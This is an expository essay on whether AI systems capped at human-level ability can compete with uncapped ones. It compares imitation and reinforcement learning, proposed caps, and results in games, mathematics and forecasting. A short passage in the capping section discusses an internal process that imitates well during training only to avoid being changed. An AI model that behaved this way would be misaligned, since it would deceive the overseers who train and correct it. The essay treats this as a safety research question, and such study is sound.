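# Whether AI Held at Human Level Can Compete With AI Trained Beyond It

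## What it means to cap an AI system at human level

An AI company can stop advancing its models once they do roughly what capable people can do. Several researchers have urged something like this, arguing mainly that people know how to live with human abilities and have no experience of anything greater. But a company that stops alone must compete against stronger products from rivals that continue. Armed forces face the same choice when they decide which systems to field. How much the limit disadvantages a company depends on how much useful ability it gives up and whether its rivals accept the same limit.

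A *capability cap* is a rule that an AI system may not exceed a stated level of ability, here roughly that of capable humans. A *capped system* is one held under such a rule, whatever the method. An *uncapped system* is one trained with no limit on how far it may exceed human performance. The cap limits only each system's ability, so the owner may still run the system faster or start a thousand copies of it.

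"Human level" is an imprecise phrase. As the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human*, people differ enormously at any given kind of mental work, and ability has many dimensions, so a machine that matches people at one task will be far ahead at another and behind at a third. By early 2025 the best language models scored about 90% on MMLU, a test that spans 57 academic subjects. That is expert level in each subject, but no single person could plausibly score so well in all of them. Whether such a model is "at human level" depends on whether it is compared with one specialist at a time or with one whole person. Whoever writes a cap has to choose the comparison, and a cap set at the best living expert in every field gives up far less capability than one set at the typical professional.

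### Learning from examples and learning from reward

Nearly all modern AI uses neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve a numerical score. The two main ways of training differ in what the score measures.

In imitation training, the score measures how well the network predicts what a person did. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends systems of this kind. In the procedure it describes, the developer collects situations and the actions people took in them. For each situation, the network gives a probability to every possible action, and training adjusts the weights so that the action the person took becomes more probable. With text, the action is the next word. The network scores best when it reproduces human probabilities exactly,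 including those of mistakes. A chess imitator therefore gets a worse score when it favours a stronger move than the one the human chose.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, something rates the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to high ratings more likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes the aim as maximising the expected sum of discounted future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward can come from people, from a computer program, or from a second network trained to predict how people would rate behaviour. Nothing in the sum refers to what a human would have done, so a system can find strategies that even the best humans had not envisioned, as AI systems have done in the board game Go.

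Developers combine imitation with reinforcement learning. According to Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, every leading language model of the time was a reinforcement learner tied to a "base" model that only predicts. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty, β × D, where D measures how far the system's probabilities have drifted from those of the base model. If β is very large, the result is close to a pure imitator, and if β is zero, nothing holds the system near human behaviour. Choosing a sensible β does not reliably keep a system at human level, because Cohen and colleagues found that the penalty is not a reliable restraint when the base model is only a learned predictor, which in practice it always is.

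### Three places to put the limit

A developer can cap a system by its training method, by its tested performance, or by what goes into it.

The first approach permits imitation but forbids reinforcement learning. It produces a *human-level imitator*, a system trained only to reproduce what humans do or say. Cohen and Hutter think such a system would very probably not cause human extinction. Their core argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would allow everyone to die if they did. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell from a person, whereas training pushes it toward output that nobody can tell from a human's.

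Most of their paper answers objections. One, from David Krueger, is that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" may be a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner that favours simple rules might settle on the superhuman version. They reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and that no human in the data has ever planned that thoroughly. This reply is persuasive for an ideal predictor but less so for a real network, which might learn to plan toward goals in general some time before it learns the human limits on planning, and would imitate people poorly in the meantime.

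Another objection is that a process with its own aims might arise inside the network and imitate well during training only to avoid being changed. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a process would not make the predictions more accurate, so training would gradually remove it. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how future networks are built.

Even if they are right on every point, their claim is only about catastrophe. An imitator trained on the writing of millions of people may be safe in their sense and still know more than any one of those people. Its level in a given field depends on the data, and nobody sets it directly.

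The AI company Conjecture proposed an approach called cognitive emulation, which would set a system's level of ability directly through the way it is built. The company distrusts large networks of every kind because nobody understands what goes on inside them. Developers would instead build systems from simpler parts that they do understand, arranged to reason as people do, so that the machines would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." Conjecture's case for safety is that people know the conditions under which human minds work tolerably well, and that laws and institutions already assume human limits. It does not claim that human minds are inherently safe. The approach would succeed if any organisation that relies on people could replace them with these systems without much change in how the organisation behaves. Conjecture said it published few technical details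 because most other developers were racing toward the most powerful systems they could make. It also conceded that its own approach was slower.

A *performance cap* limits what a system can do when tested. The developer may use any training method, including reinforcement learning, but must stop when the model reaches the limit. Of the three kinds of cap, this one leaves a developer best able to compete, because the system can perform right at the permitted level in every field that the tests cover. It also limits what people worry about, which is what the system can do. But the cap is only as reliable as the tests, because a developer may exceed the limit without noticing if the tests miss an ability. Conjecture noted that users found many of the abilities of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, long after its release.

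An *input cap* limits what goes into a system, such as computing power, data or research. Aguirre proposed two ceilings on computing power, measured in arithmetic operations. No more than 10^27 operations in total could go into a model's output, and no system could run at more than 10^20 operations per second. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the first ceiling is fifty times higher. The second is well above the 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second that a model of GPT-4's type needs to keep pace with a human reader or writer. But o3, a later OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before it answers, probably used around 10^20 operations per second, the full limit, to match human speed on a set of abstract puzzles.

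Such limits are attractive because inspectors can measure computation and only a handful of companies make the chips. But computing power is only a rough measure of ability. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that pace, after five years a fixed ceiling would allow systems that would have needed almost a hundred times as much computation at the start. He accepts that his ceilings would have to come down over time, and that a computing limit, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent AI strong enough to disrupt society. His two ceilings are therefore a backstop against runaway superintelligence, but they fall far short of capping AI at human level.

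Aguirre would cap only the combination of three properties: autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it covers) and intelligence (how well it does them). At present only humans have high levels of all three together. A machine that had them could replace people wholesale, and he thinks nobody could control one that went beyond human ability. He considers the danger manageable if any one of the three is missing. He would accept a Go program far stronger than any person, because it does nothing but play Go, and he would accept a general assistant of roughly human ability. Whoever builds a system that is high on all three would face strict legal liability. His cap gives up much less than a ban on all superhuman ability would, though he grants that a hard push on any one of the properties tends to raise the others.

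None of these authors expects capped systems to win an open race. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible", more tightly than imitators. Aguirre wants governments to stop companies and then make agreements with each other. Conjecture comes closest to relying on capped systems alone. It hoped they could speed up safety research enough to end the most dangerous period before anyone deployed something stronger.

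### The argument from competition

The case against capping alone has four premises.

1. Developers can obtain superhuman ability if they train for it.
2. Superhuman ability wins contests that matter, commercial or military.
3. Capped systems cannot make up the difference in some other way, for instance by running faster or in larger numbers.
4. Rivals will not all accept a cap.

If all four hold, a developer that caps its systems loses ground until it drops the cap or becomes irrelevant. The argument does not cover whether uncapped systems are safe. Someone can accept every step and still conclude that the race is a disaster no single participant can leave. Aguirre's view is close to this. He writes that the dynamics of the race make it very difficult for any party to stop by itself.

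He also maintains that humanity would lose "surprisingly little" by doing without superhuman general AI, since human experts using narrow tools could get most of the benefits, if more slowly. That may well be true of a world where nobody builds such AI, but a developer that forgoes it alone has to compete with developers that don't. Even if its product is only slightly worse than theirs, it can lose most of its customers.

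The premises also depend on each other. The greater an uncapped system's advantage, the more a rival gains by refusing the cap, so evidence that superhuman ability is decisive also suggests that an agreement is less likely. If capped systems can nearly keep up, each party gives up little by accepting a shared limit, and an agreement becomes easier to reach. The answers may differ by field. Superhuman ability may decide a contest between hackers but hardly matter for sorting invoices.

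How much a lead in ability is worth can be put in numbers where two sides meet head to head. Chess players use the Elo rating, which gives each player a number based on past results. If one player has rating a and the opponent has rating b, the first player's expected score per game, as *Aggregating Elo Ratings* (2026) states it, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 400 points, the exponent is −1, so the expected score is E = 1/(1 + 0.1) = 10/11, or about 0.91, which corresponds to odds of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, but the expected score rises only slightly because it cannot exceed 1.

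Under the formula, a capped system that far behind is expected to score one point in eleven. A firm competing for thousands of small contracts could perhaps survive on that share, but a state that expects to fight one decisive battle could not sensibly rely on those odds. The formula also assumes a contest, whereas much paid work only has to meet a standard. A customer for such work may not care which of two adequate systems is stronger, so a rating gap would overstate the disadvantage of being capped.

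AI already exceeds human ability in some fields. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* had already listed chess and protein structure prediction among the narrow fields where AI is more competent than people. By December 2026, general-purpose models had also passed the best humans in some fields, including mathematics. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct. In fields like these, a cap at human level means giving up ability that already exists. A developer would have to withdraw or weaken its models, and its customers would know what they had lost.

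## How far imitation falls short of training past human performance

If a cap forbids reinforcement learning, a developer loses whatever ability imitation alone cannot reach. This loss is large in board games and video games. Researchers still disagree about how large it is in language models, partly because a model trained only to imitate people can do more than its first answers show.

### Why imitators end up near the level of the people they copy

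Because training rewards an imitator for matching people, an imitator with many demonstrators reproduces their average. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, write this as

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x),

where x is a situation, y is an action, and fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that the i-th of k experts takes that action there. Suppose that every action earns some reward. The imitator's expected reward is then the average of the experts' expected rewards, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. So even a perfect imitator with unlimited data never beats the best person it copied, as long as it acts with exactly the probabilities it learned. The proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to supply the example in any given situation. If good players supplied more of the examples in the positions they handle well, the imitator might do better.

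Real imitators also make errors of their own, and these matter more as the task gets longer. Say that in the situations a demonstrator gets into, the imitator departs from the demonstrator's choice with probability ε at each step, and that a bad step costs at most 1. A slip can land the imitator somewhere no demonstrator ever was, with no examples to go by, and in the worst case every later step then goes wrong too. A slip at the first of T steps can therefore cost T, a slip at the second can cost T − 1, and so on. The expected loss is at most

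ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published a slightly looser form of the result, in which the imitator's expected total cost is at most the demonstrator's plus εT². If ε is one in a thousand, the tighter sum, εT(T+1)/2, is about 0.06 for a task of 10 steps, 5 for 100 steps and 500 for 1,000 steps, which is half the maximum possible cost.

That is a worst case, and where a mistake is easy to recover from, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. Developers can also ask the demonstrators what they would do in the situations the imitator gets into, and train on those answers. This needs people throughout training, and the target is still their own level. Reinforcement learning deals with the problem more directly, because the system practises from the positions its own mistakes lead to and is rewarded for recoveries that work.

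Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, say imitation has a performance "ceiling" because, without reward or another correcting signal, nothing pushes the learner past a flawed expert. They built a program that watches such an expert but also learns from reward, and relies on its own experience wherever the expert has nothing useful to offer. It scored up to 130% higher than a standard reinforcement learner that had no expert to watch, and it consistently beat methods that could only imitate. An AI that isn't held at human level can therefore use human examples too, and gets more out of them than one that only imitates.

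### How an imitator can beat everyone it copied

The ceiling holds only for an imitator that acts with the probabilities it learned, and developers rarely run one that way. They set a temperature, τ, and the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, but as it approaches 0, the imitator almost always takes the action it rates most likely.

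Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some chess position, and the rest split evenly between two blunders. A faithful imitator plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1 it does so about 90% of the time, and at temperatures near 0 it always does. Lowering the temperature amounts to taking a vote among the players, which can produce better play than any one of them. But this works only when the mistakes are spread across different moves. If most players make the same mistake, an imitator at a temperature near 0 makes it every time.

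Zhang and colleagues tested this on about a billion human games from the chess site Lichess. They trained several networks of 50 million weights to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without giving them the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network learned only from games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500 on a scale much like Elo. They then measured each network's strength over 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three difficulty levels.

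At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with cutoffs of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. By the Elo formula, a 500-point advantage means the network with the cutoff of 1000 should score about 95% against the best player in its training data. The network with the cutoff of 1500 did not rise above 1500. At a temperature of 1, none of the networks beat their demonstrators, as the theory predicts.

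Most of the improvement came from a few positions in each game. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the network's chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, presumably those where weak players tend to blunder.

The failure at the 1500 cutoff matters most for a capped developer. Zhang and colleagues found that players' choices in the same position varied less as the cutoff rose, so a vote among them had less to correct. They guess that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 2000 player also knows things a 1500 player doesn't. Lichess starts every new account at 1500, so the method improved beginners' play only to an ordinary standard. The researchers caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

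They also prove that an imitator can gain by pooling specialists. If each expert plays well in one part of the field and randomly elsewhere, a low-temperature imitator plays well in every part, because the random choices are divided among many options and the specialist's choice is the most common. Large language models get much of their breadth this way. A human-level imitator with the knowledge of a lawyer, a chemist and a tax accountant could be a very good product, and would do their combined work better than any one of them. But on a hard chemistry problem, it would have only the knowledge that chemists have.

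### What self-play added in Go and StarCraft

The cleanest comparison of the two kinds of training comes from AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind published in 2017. It started with only the rules of Go and learned from the results of games against itself. For comparison, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in strong players' online games, and gave it the same method of searching ahead. The human-trained network was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught version overtook it in playing strength within the first 24 hours of training. After three days, the self-taught program beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to none.

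A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and reached an Elo rating of 5185, compared with 3739 for AlphaGo Lee and 4858 for AlphaGo Master. Master, which began from human games and then improved by self-play, lost to the larger version by 89 games to 11. Master also used some features of the game that its designers had written in by hand, so its loss doesn't prove that starting from human games is harmful. The results do show how far a program can surpass its human examples once it trains on winning.

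DeepMind tested its AlphaStar system (2019) both before and after reinforcement learning on StarCraft II, a war game in which two players manage economies and armies in real time. AlphaStar first learned only by imitation, from 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3500, roughly the top 22%, and then from 16,000 wins by players rated above 6200. Playing people online, it reached an average rating of 3699, better than 84% of ranked players but near the bottom of the range it had copied. Compounding error over a game's thousands of steps would produce this result, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. After 44 days of reinforcement learning against a league of other versions of itself, AlphaStar was rated 6275, 6048 and 5835 with the game's three armies, above 99.8% of ranked players.

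AlphaStar used reward in addition to imitation, not in place of it. Reinforcement learning started from the imitator, and a penalty kept later versions from drifting too far from human play. Both games also suit reinforcement learning unusually well, because a program can easily play millions of rounds and the rules determine who won.

### Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities

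A language model that has not yet had reinforcement learning is called a base model, and it essentially imitates human text. Developers can then use reinforcement learning to train it on problems with a *verifier*, a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is right. Scores on mathematics and programming rise sharply. The model may have learned something new, or it may now do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

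To test whether training gives a model new abilities or makes old ones more reliable, researchers give the model k attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, a measure called pass@k. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts will usually fail on a single try, but it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 independent tries. If a base model with many attempts solves everything the trained model solves, training has only made old abilities more reliable.

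*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, across several model families and tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved on a school mathematics test, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems.

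The same experiments showed that a model can gain new reasoning by imitating a stronger model. If a cap only banned reinforcement learning, a company could therefore comply with it while training a model to imitate someone else's uncapped system. The rule would also have to specify which sources a model may imitate, and the internet now includes a great deal of text written by AI.

Later work has narrowed down what reinforcement learning changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 4 billion weights on 120 problems from a difficult American school competition. Reinforcement learning had raised its single-attempt score from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers, but wherever the trained model's top choice for the next word, or piece of a word, differed, they used that instead. These replacements, at about 4% of positions,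 recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain.

They also tried the language-model version of the chess method, favouring whole answers that were already likely under the base model. It helped on an easier test but gave no consistent gain on the competition problems. Voting out mistakes was not enough on those problems because the base model needed to take a few particular steps that it would not usually take, even though it could finish the solution once it had.

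The changes are few, but they can be hard to find, and in this experiment the only way to find them was to train the model by reinforcement learning first. A developer that uses only imitation gets the base model's 10%, plus whatever it can recover by sampling more attempts and checking them.

Evidence on the other side comes from tasks where a system must act, look at the result and act again. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used questions that need two searches, where the second depends on what the first one found, such as the nationality of a film's director. They trained one copy of a model by reinforcement learning on 200 problems and another to imitate worked solutions to the same problems. The original model and both copies then had 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions, with up to five searches per attempt. The original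 model solved 77 questions at least once, the copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and the copy trained by imitation solved 73.

The reinforcement learner solved five questions that the untrained model missed, but missed one that the untrained model solved, and this difference could easily be chance. Its lead over the imitator is less likely to be chance, since it solved nine questions that the imitator missed and missed only one that the imitator solved. But the researchers assembled the worked solutions for the imitator to learn from using the answer key instead of recording people at work, and examples from skilled searchers might have taught it better. On pairs of searches that did not depend on each other, imitation did about as well as reinforcement learning.

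Two studies suggest how both sets of results could be right. Carnegie Mellon's *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial reasoning problems, built so that the researchers could control exactly what a model had already seen. Reinforcement learning extended what the model could solve in 128 attempts only if the earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems lay at the edge of the model's ability. This is consistent with how the training works, since a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail or all succeed, because no attempt earns more than another.

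In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-weight model by reinforcement learning without any human examples of reasoning. They report that an early phase of training widened the range of problems the model could solve, and a long phase after that made it more reliable within that range. The model also learned from fewer examples and reached a higher level of performance than a version about a tenth its size. Much of the pessimistic evidence about reinforcement learning comes from far smaller models and shorter training, so it may understate what a leading company gets from the method.

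### Robots that outdo their operators

Robot makers rely heavily on imitation. An operator steers the machine through a task by remote control, and a network learns to reproduce the movements. Robots trained this way also copy the operator's speed, which tends to be slow because remote control is awkward. *VOLT* (2026) found that playing everything back faster causes failures wherever the motion has to be precise, so its method speeds up only the stretches of a demonstration that can safely go faster. *RePace* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) chooses the speed more finely, because even one smooth stretch can contain a moment of careful alignment. In both cases the robot still learns by imitation, from demonstrations that engineers have edited.

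Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, went further and chose three tasks at which skilled operators using remote control almost always failed: carrying a plate of loose tomatoes, passing a marker between two grippers and standing it on end, and pouring wine into a glass held by a robotic hand. It was easy to tell what went wrong, and a coding program turned the likely failures into software limits, such as how far the plate could tilt, and revised the limits after each round of attempts. Operators working within them succeeded 70 to 90% of the time, up from 0 to 10%. Robots trained on the resulting data, with the limits still active, succeeded 60 to 70% of the time.

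The robots therefore learned by imitation to do tasks that no operator could demonstrate by remote control without help. But most people can carry a plate of tomatoes with their own hands, so the difficulty came from the remote control. These results bring robots closer to ordinary human skill, but they provide little evidence about whether imitation can take them beyond it.

### Copying a learner without copying its learning

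The comparisons so far cover only what a system can do when training ends. People keep learning throughout their lives, and a system trained to imitate them might not. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that imitation can copy a learner as it is at one moment but cannot, in practice, copy the process by which the learner improves.

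In his example, a program learns the video game Breakout by reinforcement learning. It has one rule for choosing the next move and another that permanently changes its weights after experience. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, is trained to predict the program's moves over a million rounds of improvement. The transformer's weights are then frozen, as they usually are when developers release a model, and it plays the game. It may well play as the program did at some stage of the program's training. To go on *improving* as the program did, it would have to work out the effect of millions of changes to the program's weights without changing its own.

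An ideal imitator that could search through every possible program could imitate a learning process, because it would eventually find the learning program itself. A transformer can only learn the closest approximation that its fixed architecture allows. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning process leads to is to run it and actually update the weights, at which point the system is no longer an imitator. He does not conclude that language models are weak or that they cannot lead to superintelligence.

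Byrnes argues that a language model cannot make up for fixed weights by writing notes to itself and reading them later. He imagines a model trained on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given textbooks on the subject. He predicts that it could not build on them. Each idea in the subject depends on several others, and the model would have to make sense of them all afresh for every word it wrote, within the fixed number of steps its network allows. It would have the same trouble following its own notes. A person would spend months learning the subject, and would understand the notes because of the changes that learning had made in them.

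A critic commenting under the essay replied that a model could write explanations suited to its own way of reading, and get better at this through reinforcement learning. No one in that exchange could point to a model trained without linear algebra, so both sides were relying on predictions. Byrnes also proposed a test that would need few resources. Researchers would record a learning program's progress, cut the record off well before the program reaches its best, train an imitator on what is left, and see whether the imitator keeps improving past the cutoff. A commenter offered a published graph as proof that this happens, then admitted misreading it.

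If Byrnes is right, a frozen human-level imitator is like a professional who knows everything up to a certain date and never gets better at the job. That may hardly matter where the work changes slowly. But over years of research into something new, a rival system that learns from its own results would pull steadily ahead, even if both started at the same level.

Other researchers accept much of this but think it matters less than it seems. In their view, imitation supplies most of what a useful system needs, and a modest amount of reinforcement learning, or an occasional update of the weights on the system's own best work, supplies the rest. The critic who commented on Byrnes's essay similarly argues that automating AI research may not require inventing a new branch of mathematics, because the main ideas are already in the training text and plenty of easy improvements remain. The finding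 that 4% of word choices account for most of the gain from reinforcement learning fits this view. AlphaStar fits it poorly, since its imitator needed weeks of intensive reinforcement learning to get from good to excellent, although one video game offers far less human material to copy than all written language does.

The reply gives up pure imitation, which is a problem for a developer deciding whether to accept a cap. Cohen and Hutter's case for safety depends on the system doing only what a person might do, and further training on results works against that. A program that learns Pac-Man from players who always spare the ghosts will soon start eating them if it is then trained on its score. Nobody has measured how much of this training a system can take before the original argument stops applying, and the penalty meant to keep a model close to its base does not reliably do so. A developer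 that adds the light training to stay competitive would need another way to keep the system at human level, most likely a performance cap with tests good enough to detect when the training has gone too far.

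## Which kinds of work reward superhuman ability most

Human-level ability is enough for many kinds of work, and a developer that caps its systems at that level loses little in them. In other kinds, a developer with a slight lead in ability gets nearly all the reward. The difference depends on how fast the payoff rises as ability passes the human level, and most work follows one of four patterns.

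### Four ways payoff can rise with ability

For work that only has to meet a standard, such as filing invoices, the payoff jumps once a system is good enough and then stays flat. The standard can be stricter than it looks when a job has many steps. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%. But people manage long jobs by checking their work as they go, and a capped system can do the same.

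In forecasting, chance sets a ceiling. Forecasters often grade a prediction by its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

Skill can only reduce the part of a forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, that comes from misjudging the probability. If an event has a true probability of 0.8, a perfect forecaster says 0.8 and has an expected score of 0.16. Someone who says 0.7 has an expected score of 0.17, and someone who knows nothing and says 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25. Moving from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the expected score by 0.08, while moving from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers it by only 0.01. If good human forecasters usually get within about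 0.1 of the true probability, no machine can beat them by much.

Contests have no such ceiling, because a player only has to be better than the opponent. Under the Elo formula, a 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76 per game, however strong the two players are. If the games are independent and none ends in a draw, the stronger player wins a best-of-seven match about 94% of the time.

Research results accumulate, and researchers can discard failed attempts and keep the one that worked, so a system's best result matters more than its average. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a theorem stays proved once someone has proved it, with Go, where professionals can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become. If the hardest step of a problem is beyond human ability, a system capped at human level may contribute nothing to solving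 it, however good the rest of its work is.

### When something other than intelligence runs short

In economics, the marginal return to labour or capital is how much one more unit adds while everything else stays the same. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied the idea to intelligence in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he gives the example of an air force that needs both planes and pilots. Hiring more pilots doesn't help much if it has run out of planes. Extra intelligence likewise adds little when something else the work needs is scarce.

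Amodei names five things that can limit what intelligence achieves. Experiments on cells, animals and machines take a certain amount of time, however clever the experimenter. Some questions need data that nobody has collected. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. People slow progress through laws, habits and distrust. The laws of physics also set limits that no intelligence can exceed.

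A simple formula shows how quickly the returns to intelligence can fall. Let output be 2IP/(I + P), a standard form for two inputs that are both required, where I is the amount of intelligence and P is the amount of everything else. When I and P are both 1, output is 1. If P stays at 1, ten times the intelligence raises output to only 1.82, and no amount of intelligence can raise it past 2.

The formula assumes that intelligence can never do much to replace the other input, which is the point in dispute. Amodei expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but he thinks it will overcome many of these limits over time, for instance through experiments designed to yield more data. Some critics think he still overestimates the limits, since nobody can rule out workarounds that only a far more capable system would find.

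### Mathematics

Few of these limits apply to mathematics. It needs no laboratory or patients, and a computer can check a finished proof. By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Most individual attempts still fail. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results were full solutions, which is roughly 6% of the problems tried. Another 27% settled special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching through many cases. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 on average.

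Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They point out that companies announce their successes and seldom their failures, so outsiders rarely know the success rate. They chose 68 problems for interest and difficulty, all still open in August 2026, and gave five AI systems up to $300 to spend on each problem without human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none.

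The run solved problems nobody had solved before and cost at most $20,400, or about $10,000 for each problem solved. Its 3% success rate would be useless in an office job, but where a computer can check the answers and failures waste only computing time, a system that rarely succeeds at something beyond people is still valuable. The best guide to what a capped system would achieve is the record of human mathematicians, who resolved fewer of the 100 famous problems in over three decades than were resolved in those six months. Some of that difference comes from the speed and number of the machines, which a capability cap would still allow.

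The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, although he expects such work to eventually advance the rest of science and technology. A company that took no part in this wave of discoveries would therefore have lost prestige, and perhaps recruits, well before it lost any revenue.

Mathematics is also becoming more of a contest. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that AI is using up good open problems faster than new ones appear. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it first, and Tao fears that researchers will respond by no longer sharing promising ideas. Mathematicians restricted to capped systems could still build on what others published, but they would often lose the race to publish.

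### Forecasting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that results like these will spread to most other fields. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that there are few real-world mental tasks in which people are so limited that AI can far outperform them, as it did in chess. In many other tasks, they think, people are already close to the best possible performance, and most of the remaining error is chance. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the forecasters work in teams with simple software.

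The Brier example shows why this could be right, but it takes the "true probability" as given. What looks like chance may be something the forecaster doesn't know. Suppose human experts give each of a large set of events an 80% chance, but three quarters of the events have a 95% chance and the rest have a 35% chance. If no human can tell which are which, the experts can do no better than an average score of 0.16. A system that could tell the two groups apart would score about 0.09. So the ceiling holds only if no better analyst could find the pattern.

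ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. It uses two kinds of question, which Epoch AI describes as "market" questions from prediction markets and "dataset" questions that a program generates from databases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in an earlier round, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year.

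The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them, which weakens the comparison. Good Judgment, the firm the superforecasters work for, had disputed earlier claims of parity. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives the best AI's score on market questions in spring 2026 as 0.059, against 0.039 for its own forecasters. The AI's error was about 50% larger, but the absolute difference was only 0.02.

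A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human data because people and bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters, on a scale where zero means a tie. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

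AI caught up with the best human forecasters within about a year, but nobody has yet shown that it can clearly surpass them. *AI as Normal Technology* implies that scores should level off at about this point. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, says that events have already falsified the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats forecasting as a test of whether the human level is special, and expects a decisive answer within two years. There is some reason to expect further gains, because Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the bots still fail at simple things, such as web pages they cannot open.

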